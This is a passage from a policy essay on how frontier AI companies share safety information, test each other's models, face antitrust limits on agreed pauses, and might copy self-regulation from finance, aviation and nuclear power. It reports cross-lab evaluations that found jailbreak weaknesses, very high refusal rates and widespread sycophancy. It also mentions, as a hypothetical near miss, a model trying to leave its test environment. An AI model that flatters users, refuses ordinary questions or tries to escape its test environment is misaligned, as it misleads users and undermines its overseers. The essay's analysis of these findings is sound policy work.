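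The Forum has not said how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them or how often a recipient changed a safeguard as a result. Outsiders can't check what members promised either. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a forum comment, notes that the full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June that sharing channels should focus on "signal rather than volume" (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He is right that counting reports would encourage trivial ones. But the Forum could publish how many safeguards members changed because of warnings. That would embarrass nobody and be much better evidence than a general statement of success.

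Forum members have cooperated most visibly against Chinese competitors. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers without permission. US authorities estimate that this costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

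The three companies cooperate on this because they all lose money to the same outsiders and give away little by warning one another. There is also a safety argument for cooperating. Meserole explained to Congress that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can use it freely if its developer releases it openly. Still, the case shows only that rivals share information when it protects their income. A company telling its rivals about a dangerous flaw in its own training methods would be better evidence that they share for the sake of safety.

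Membership of the Forum doesn't guarantee openness in general. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies on information sharing in December, using ten indicators that cover much more than exchanges between rivals. Anthropic received an A-, OpenAI a B and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, a Forum member, came last with a D-, behind xAI and three Chinese developers, none of which were members.

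Those outsiders are a problem for the agreement. xAI signed the Joint Commitment but was still not a Forum member in June 2026, so a jailbreak that all six members had blocked might still have worked on xAI's models. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier developers. In September Lehane also said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, but gave little detail about what they were exchanging.

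### Testing each other's models

A company can also learn about its weaknesses by letting a rival look for them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

Each company found faults in the other's models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in tests for made-up facts, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o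 and GPT-4.1. Anthropic also found that every model it tested except o3 was to some degree sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell users what they want to hear.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the design limited what they had to reveal. OpenAI tested Claude through the same public interface that paying customers use, so Anthropic didn't have to share its weights or training methods. Each company brought tests that the other hadn't built its models to pass. They published their results in August, even though Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine.

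But the exercise covered only models that the public could already use, so it couldn't stop a dangerous release. By the time the results appeared in August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. OpenAI also warned against sweeping comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. Participation was voluntary, so a developer with something serious to hide would presumably have declined. American nuclear operators, by contrast, can't easily refuse to have their plants inspected by other operators.

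The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to a new agreement to test each other's models. Testing unreleased models would be more useful than repeating the 2025 exercise, but the tester would learn how strong its rival's next product was, perhaps weeks before launch, and might rush its own. An independent evaluator could run both companies' tests and give each company only the results for its own model.

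### Lessons from cybersecurity

American industries have had Information Sharing and Analysis Centers since the late 1990s, when a presidential directive encouraged companies to set them up. Members report attacks and weaknesses to the centre, which analyses them and warns everyone else. Nineteen leading technology companies announced one for their industry in January 2001.

Early reporting to the sharing centres was poor. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified a sharing centre. The survey is too old to show how the centres perform today, but it fits the prediction that membership alone won't make companies report, since joining was voluntary and nothing rewarded members for reporting fully.

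A neutral organisation is supposed to solve part of this problem, because a company may tell an organisation it trusts what it would never tell a competitor. But the organisation has to earn that trust. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, a government-funded centre for reports of software flaws, accusing it of passing information about flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose also describe a hacker who intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. A centre that collected every frontier developer's jailbreaks would be an even more attractive target for hackers.

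In 2015 Congress tried to reduce the legal risk of sharing information about cyber threats by protecting companies from lawsuits and giving them an antitrust exemption when they shared it in approved ways. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI companies. Legal protection removes both a good reason for silence and a convenient excuse. It doesn't address free-riding, embarrassment or the value of a lead over competitors, so a company that mainly worries about its share price will still stay silent.

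### Lessons from aviation

Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for cooperation on safety. Airlines learned its value from a crash in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their instructions for approaching Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made much the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

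The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before it circulates the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. The system has since received well over a million reports.

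Aviation's incident reporting system combines a neutral recipient, anonymity and protection from punishment. The AI industry could copy the neutral recipient and the protection fairly easily. An office that cannot fine anyone could collect developers' reports of near misses, such as a model that tried to leave its test environment and failed. As in aviation, the protection would have to exclude serious harm and deliberate violations. Otherwise a company could skip a required test, report itself the next day and escape punishment.

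Anonymity is harder to give AI developers than pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. If a report described a huge swarm of agents attacking a platform for sharing models, everyone in the industry would know whose agents they were. Whoever receives the reports could combine several incidents into one warning, but the delay would leave other developers exposed. Employees might be easier to protect than their employers, because a researcher at a large AI company is less conspicuous than the company. Aviation relies on individuals who report their own mistakes and get something in return.

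### Who should receive the warning?

A sharing body could address free-riding through reciprocity, giving its most useful material only to members that contribute. The example with companies A and B suggests that this could work. But a member can regularly contribute minor findings while withholding an important one. Excluding a company also harms its users, who remain exposed to a jailbreak that every other developer has fixed. It would be more sensible to give urgent warnings to everyone and reserve research results and test data for contributors.

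Companies can avoid most of the commercial cost of sharing by telling the government instead of rivals, because an official who learns that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking has no competing product to improve. Many frontier developers already have voluntary channels with CAISI, and California requires them to report certain incidents. But companies worry about what else the government might do with the information. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on when material that companies volunteer to an agency could become public.

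The Frontier Model Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reporting. Companies would tell other members less about a problem if doing so automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator. This argument is persuasive for near misses and early warning signs. For serious incidents, the separation would be a bad rule, because six competitors could then know about a danger that the government didn't. A company should have to report a model that causes real harm whether or not it has told its rivals.

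A report to government protects other developers only if someone passes the warning on. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, an agency has to confirm it, remove anything that reveals the reporting company's secrets, and alert the other companies before criminals find it. That takes technical staff available at short notice, and the Forum rightly warns that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond.

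## Can competitors lawfully agree on common rules, and whom would the rules favour?

Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing on how much they will sell. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for three more months of testing, customers would have to pay for older models in the meantime. Three oil companies that agreed to pump less would hurt their customers in much the same way. The AI companies would have a better motive, but American courts have given such motives little weight.

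### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", so courts won't consider any justification for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause could be illegal per se because in form it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

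An agreement not to sell a product at all, such as a voice-cloning tool, raises the same problem, as does an agreement to punish an outsider. If the signatories of the Joint Commitment agreed that Nvidia should sell no chips to a developer that skipped its safety tests, the penalty would be powerful, but it would also be a boycott, which can be illegal per se too.

Four paying subscribers to AI services have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the four companies of making it mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the heads of the other three publicly supported him. The subscribers accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they object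 to the "shortcut" of a private agreement. Supportive posts on the same day are weak evidence of an agreement, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to defend the case.

Losing would cost much more, because successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month slowdown made the service worth 10 per cent less. The subscribers have lost $12 each, or $120 million in total, so the companies owe $360 million. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials had decided not to.

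### Three Supreme Court cases

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an argument very close to the one about an AI race. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who compete on price will cut corners, and that people will die when their buildings fail. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition in their own industry was dangerous, and they had to ask Congress for any exception.

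The engineers' ban covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones. An AI pause that began only when a model failed a specific test would be narrower. Felstead thinks a court might also treat it more leniently because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, though no court has yet said so.

In the second case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company used a safety standard against a rival. The society's boiler code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) recounts that in 1971 Hydrolevel, a new entrant, won a major customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code. He and his colleagues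 worked out a question about such delays with the subcommittee's chairman, who then answered it on the society's letterhead in a way that made Hydrolevel's device look unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the answer to customers.

The Court ruled six to three that the society itself was liable, although it had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the letter. Two well-placed people had only needed to give a favourable interpretation of the code, without rewriting it, and an AI standards body would constantly have to interpret phrases such as "adequate safeguards".

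*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a private association's vote on whether its electrical code should permit plastic pipes for wiring as well as steel ones. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and paid their expenses. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million, before the damages were tripled under antitrust law. The steel companies argued that they had been lobbying, since many state and local governments adopted the code as law. American law protects companies that jointly lobby a government, even for selfish reasons. The Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover packing the vote of a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

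AI companies can therefore lawfully join in asking Congress for a mandatory pause, but they take a legal risk if they agree on the same pause among themselves.

### Four kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

| Cooperation | Legal risk in the United States | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Low | Each company still decides what to do with its results |
| Shared threat reports | Low, if they contain nothing about prices or product plans | Reports on attackers don't reduce competition, but a report on an unreleased model may reveal a launch date |
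| Common release thresholds | Moderate if each company may ignore them, high if they are binding | Binding thresholds replace each company's own decision about what to sell |
| Agreed pauses | High | They directly limit output |

The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, although one company's failed test still stops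 another company's product. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk.

The legally safest kind of pause is the weakest in practice, because a pause holds only if companies commit to it, check on each other and penalise anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that these features would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Antitrust law therefore makes it hard for the companies to punish cheating themselves. Felstead prefers a statute that orders developers to stop at stated thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

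The Joint Commitment looks fairly safe because each company sets its own minimum standards, so the signatories have not agreed on what to release or when. Their meetings on best practices could become riskier if the companies began discussing common thresholds there. The president's presence at the signing wouldn't protect them, since the Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies, that informal approval from officials does not excuse a price-fixing agreement.

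Legal caution also limits cooperation that is probably lawful. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. These companies lose money to distillation and want to stop it, so they are less likely to be using antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate.

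### What protection do standards bodies have?

After *Hydrolevel*, a standards body could owe triple damages for its volunteers' misconduct. Congress reduced this risk in 2004 with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. The Act requires courts to judge a standards body's work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time pays only single damages if it loses. To qualify, a body must develop voluntary standards through an open process with balanced interests, a right of appeal and general agreement. The Act does not protect price fixing or dividing up markets.

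A standards body of the kind Hassabis wants could probably qualify at first. Qualifying might become harder later, when its tests would be secret and compulsory. More importantly, the Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, so Google and OpenAI would still face triple damages for anything they agreed in its meetings.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". It allows an exception if an agreement brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies could argue that a short pause qualifies, which is more than *Professional Engineers* seems to offer, but they would have to prove all four points. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also give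 standards some protection if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, access is fair and compliance is voluntary, but a binding release threshold fails the last condition.

Carmakers have also broken European law by agreeing to limit safety measures. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions more thoroughly than the law required. (Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.) AI companies could do something similar by agreeing on a common safety standard and quietly treating it as a maximum. Any common rule should therefore leave each company free to do more than it requires.

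The EU's Code of Practice largely avoids the competition-law problem because each developer makes its commitments to the Commission under a law, rather than to its competitors.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. It covers six kinds of risk, including foreign theft of models, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that could lead to one of the other dangers. The list does not include fraud or harm to children.

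Companies could in good faith share information about these risks or help one another address them. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk, though an "insubstantial part" of the action could serve another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

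The bill might also make a pause easier to enforce. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so a company that left an illegal pause early would face little legal risk from its partners. If the pause were lawful, the partners might be able to sue.

Just Security's article, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute, considers abuse "highly unlikely" because of these safeguards. The burden of proof is serious, since every AI company that delays a rival's release also gains commercially from the delay. But the notice to the Justice Department would be secret, so customers and smaller developers might not know that the leading companies had agreed to hold something back. The clause that rules out price-fixing, market division and boycotts also applies only to the part of the bill on sharing information, not the part on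 agreed delays, although the sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), says all three stay illegal. A court might still rule them out by asking whether safety was the exclusive purpose, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words.

The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*, and a companion bill in the House has co-sponsors from both parties. Neither appears to have passed by early December, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Senators had also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, and at one point secured a narrow one, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said that "there is no world" in which he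 would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

### What have US antitrust officials said?

The Justice Department and the FTC have said little that a company's lawyers could rely on. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. In April, Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said he was open to "creative solutions" but had to crack down on unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

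The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile in September. Speaking for himself, he said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

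Officials could do more without Congress. In 2014 the same two agencies declared that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing information about cyber threats. A similar statement on sharing information about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities would be easy to issue and would cover the less controversial half of the bill. But such statements don't stop private lawsuits, which is one reason Congress passed a law on cyber threats in 2015.

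OpenAI's position that it can cooperate on safety without an exemption is reasonable for shared tests and threat reports, but relying on it for an agreed pause would be legally risky.

### Who can afford the rules?

Ferguson complains that the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Even sincerely written rules can have this effect, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that safety staff, audits and lawyers cost any developer $20 million a year, and that each developer's profit before these costs is 20 per cent of its revenue.

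| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Profit before compliance costs | $4 billion | $40 million |
| Compliance costs | $20 million | $20 million |
| Compliance costs as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 10% |
| Profit after compliance costs | $3.98 billion | $20 million |

Complying with the same rules takes half of the small developer's profit and 0.5 per cent of the large one's. A company needs revenue of at least $100 million ($20 million ÷ 0.2) to cover the cost of compliance. If that cost doubled, the small developer would make no profit, while the large one would lose 1 per cent of its profit and might accept that in return for fewer competitors.

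Delays are also harder on small companies. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month can survive for a year without revenue. A 30-day review before its first release uses up a twelfth of that time. A large company can keep selling its previous model during the review.

Common rules would also favour companies whose existing practices are close to them. If a common standard resembled Anthropic's safety framework, Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses and came last in Stelling and colleagues' scoring, would have much more new work to do than Anthropic. The main forum for discussing such rules, the Frontier Model Forum, has no start-ups among its members, so it excludes the start-ups that most need advice on them.

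For frontier AI, though, this argument is weaker than the table suggests. Training a frontier model costs so much that $20 million for compliance would rarely keep a company out of the market. Chips, electricity and data centres are much bigger obstacles, and Ferguson himself identified them as the main competitive risks in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Compliance costs become a serious barrier when rules written for frontier developers also apply to companies well below the frontier.

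### Rules that open models cannot meet

Developers of open models have a different objection, that they couldn't follow some rules however much they spent. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, withdraw it or block a user. A rule that requires monitoring or a recall would therefore in effect ban open release. Open-model developers raised this problem in 2024, when an early version of California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators then limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

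In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture AI regulation. Meta was giving away its own models, so it had a commercial interest too. But the suspicion is fair, because open models take customers from companies that charge for access, and those companies would have a large say in the standards.

Common safeguards can also leave users without an alternative model. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company turned to a Chinese model because the guardrails on American models hindered its defence, according to a Fortune report listed in Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*. If every available model had followed the same rules, the company would have had no other model to use.

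However, open models carry an extra risk because, as Just Security notes, anyone can cheaply train away their refusals. A fair rule would limit how much a model can help an attacker after such tampering, and let developers choose how to meet that limit. Some open models would fail, but only because of what they can do. A rule that required every developer to monitor its users would ban even a harmless open model.

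### Can a standards body be fair to small rivals?

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. California and New York do this by revenue, and Hassabis would do it by capability. Draft federal legislation in June also focused on frontier developers and left most companies that only use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

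A revenue threshold protects small companies best, but it exempts a start-up with little revenue and a dangerous model. A capability threshold would cover that model but burden the start-up. Charging for tests in proportion to revenue would reduce that burden. If a standards body charged 0.1 per cent of revenue, the large developer in the example would pay $20 million and the small one $200,000 for the same tests. The large companies would be subsidising their challengers, so their reaction to this idea would be good evidence of their motives.

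Open membership is another common answer, but it was not enough in *Allied Tube*, where the steel companies won the vote because anyone could join. A body with open membership also needs to limit how many votes one company or industry can control, and perhaps to count a company's suppliers and agents towards its share.

Hassabis's proposed board has independent and open-source seats, but one analyst whom Kahn quotes still called the plan a "self-serving roadmap". The heads of Box and Block, which largely build on other companies' models and would suffer from higher prices, endorsed it. Independent directors would make it harder for the leading developers to write rules openly against their rivals, but they would have been little help to Hydrolevel, whose problem began with a letter from a subcommittee. So the people who interpret the rules need to be as independent as the board. A developer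 whose model fails should also be able to see the reasons and appeal to someone who doesn't work for a competitor.

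## What happened when other industries tried this arrangement?

American securities brokers have regulated themselves under government supervision for more than eighty years. FINRA, the body that Hassabis and other AI leaders want to copy, grew out of that experience. Nuclear operators, electricity companies, chemical manufacturers and Boeing have also policed themselves. Self-regulation has worked best for nuclear plants and the electricity grid, where neighbouring companies had little reason to compete and a public regulator could punish them.

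### FINRA's powers and its predecessor's failure

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let an association of brokers register with the SEC and regulate its own members. The association's rules had to prevent fraud, discipline members and protect investors, among other conditions (Mercatus Center). Brokers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) a year later. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA (Heritage Foundation, 2017).

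FINRA writes rules for about 3,200 securities firms, subject to the SEC's approval, and checks compliance. It can fine a firm or expel it, which usually puts it out of the securities business. The industry pays for this through fees, with no taxpayer money. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives operating revenue of about $1.7 billion. In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for a specific cause. It barred 187 people from the industry and expelled one firm.

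*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The board has a public majority because of a scandal in the 1990s, when FINRA's predecessor, NASD, both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market.

Dealers on Nasdaq bought shares at one price, sold them at a slightly higher one and kept the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛, which kept the spread in those stocks at 25 cents or more. Competition among the market's more than 500 dealers should have kept spreads narrower. At a 25-cent spread, an ordinary investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again lost $250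 to the dealers, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) showed that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using odd eighths on 27 May, and that the average spread fell by nearly half. Lower dealing costs can't explain so large a fall overnight.

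In *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, Benston (2020) objects that about half of the New York Stock Exchange stocks in the study also had their best prices in even eighths, and that Christie and Schultz inferred collusion because they could find no other explanation. This is a fair criticism of a study based on prices alone, but the SEC later questioned traders under oath and reviewed thousands of hours of their recorded telephone calls.

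The SEC's 1996 report describes an unwritten rule that a dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more should quote only in even eighths of a dollar. Several traders told investigators that senior colleagues had trained them to do this. A dealer who offered customers a better price could expect complaining phone calls, and some competitors might refuse to trade with him. Quotes for more than 80 per cent of the main Nasdaq stocks followed the pattern. The Justice Department found no sign that all the dealers had met and agreed on the convention, but its complaint, which GovInfo summarises, still treated it as price-fixing. Dealers eventually paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

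NASD had known about the convention for years. In June 1990, members of its trading committee discussed it in front of NASD staff, called it an "ethic" and decided to leave it to a trade association. In 1992, a senior executive wrote a memo warning that dealers were pressuring anyone who narrowed a spread, and recommended protecting those who did. His superiors received the memo but did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz published their study, NASD denied the problem and paid for research to discredit them. One contract with an outside economist allowed NASD to suppress his results for $1,000.

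The dealers' firms had a majority or close to it on NASD's board. Committees of members decided whether the staff could bring a case, then judged it, and also decided which new firms could join. In 1994, brokers who used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to honour their quoted prices. That year NASD brought only two formal cases of this kind against members that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest firms. It put substantial effort into investigating the small-order brokers, whom the dealers disliked. A New York committee made up largely of people from dealers' firms delayed applications from similar brokers and imposed conditions that weren't in the rules. NASD managers also asked member firms to rate individual examiners.

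NASD settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It accepted a board with a public majority, separated its regulatory work from running the market, brought in professional hearing officers and committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement. The SEC also changed the market's rules so that, from January 1997, when dealers posted better prices on private electronic networks, those prices had to appear in the public quotes (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003).

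The SEC accepted some of the blame. In 1963, its own staff had described spreads set by committee and cosy relations between dealers. The SEC had legal powers and had watched this market for decades, but two academics exposed the problem. They could do so because share prices were public. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable record of its safety tests.

### Does FINRA work now?

The SEC's role in regulating brokers grew over time, according to an article for the Cato Institute. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over private regulators' rules and punishments, and after 1996 the industry lost its majority on NASD's board. By 2017 the Heritage Foundation was arguing that FINRA was no longer a true self-regulatory organisation. The brokers'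 system became more trustworthy as it became less self-regulating, which weakens the case for citing it as proof that an industry can regulate itself.

Critics still find FINRA too gentle. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although one consultancy that advises securities lawyers counted at least 13 candidates.

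FINRA has also been easing its oversight. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that it is moving certain firms from examinations every four years to every six and settling more problems informally. In 2025 it returned $150 million in fees to its members, about twice what it took in from fines and similar income. None of this proves that brokers are cheating more. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a good regulator to settle most problems informally. One expulsion in a year may mean that the threat of expulsion works or that FINRA prefers not to use it, and the annual figures aren't enough to tell which.

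The public majority may not last. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), a post on a small news site, claims that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority again. If that is right and the SEC agrees, a safeguard that took a national scandal to create will have lasted about thirty years. Even a board with a public majority may not keep serving the public. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public governors' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities.

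### From thousands of members to six

A version of FINRA for frontier AI would have perhaps six members, which would make monitoring easier. FINRA's examiners have to choose which of 3,200 firms to visit, but an AI body could keep a team in every member company all year.

Almost everything else is harder with only six members. A broker accused of misconduct may face a panel that includes people from other firms, but FINRA has thousands of firms and can easily find some that don't compete with his. If the six members were AI companies, every industry panelist would work for a direct rival. FINRA can also spot an unusual firm by comparing it with hundreds of similar ones, but six companies are too few to establish what is normal. Customers of an expelled brokerage can choose from thousands of others, whereas expelling one frontier developer could remove a sixth of the market and a supplier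 to the government.

Money also gives each member more influence. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. A body with 200 of them would need $200 million a year for salaries, or about $33 million from each of six members. Any one company could then threaten to withhold a sixth of that money. Thomas would avoid this by charging the companies that rent out computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers.

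Thomas also wants independent governors to outnumber the industry's by two or three, and the members to elect the industry's governors instead of each company having a seat. Both ideas are sensible, but he would require new independents to win majority support from the industry governors as well as the sitting independents. FINRA's industry governors represent a very mixed trade, whereas governors elected by a few AI companies could block anyone those companies all found too strict. Thomas reasonably expects rivals to want each other scrutinised, since the same rule may burden one company much more than another. That protects the public where the companies disagree, but not where they all prefer a weak rule. On Nasdaq, even 500 dealers managed to keep a convention that suited them.

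American finance has already tried voluntary supervision of a few very powerful firms. In 2004 the SEC invited the largest investment banks to let it supervise their whole groups, and five accepted it as their main supervisor: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They could withdraw at any time. By the end of September 2008 Lehman had gone bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill had sold themselves to avoid bankruptcy, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme, saying it was now abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". The financial crisis had many causes, and some ordinary banks failed despite compulsory supervision. Still, this programme was closer to the Joint Commitment than FINRA is, in both its size and its terms of membership.

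### Nuclear power: confidential grades and a shared fate

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident harmed few people, if any, but every nuclear company in the country faced the public's anger. The industry's executives concluded that one more accident anywhere could close all their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) named his book on what followed *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament.

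By the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American operator joined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, already had detailed rules, most of them about equipment. INPO wrote broader standards on how to run a plant well, including training, maintenance and management.

Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies visits each plant for about two weeks. They watch operators work, interview them and look for bad habits that no rule covers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the grade to the company's chief executive, but does not make it public. At a yearly meeting that Rees describes, INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives one another's grades, company by company.

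Financial pressure added to the embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to members' plants, requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires all operators to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more harm than that plant's own insurance covers. Each company could owe more than $100 million per reactor, so it has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

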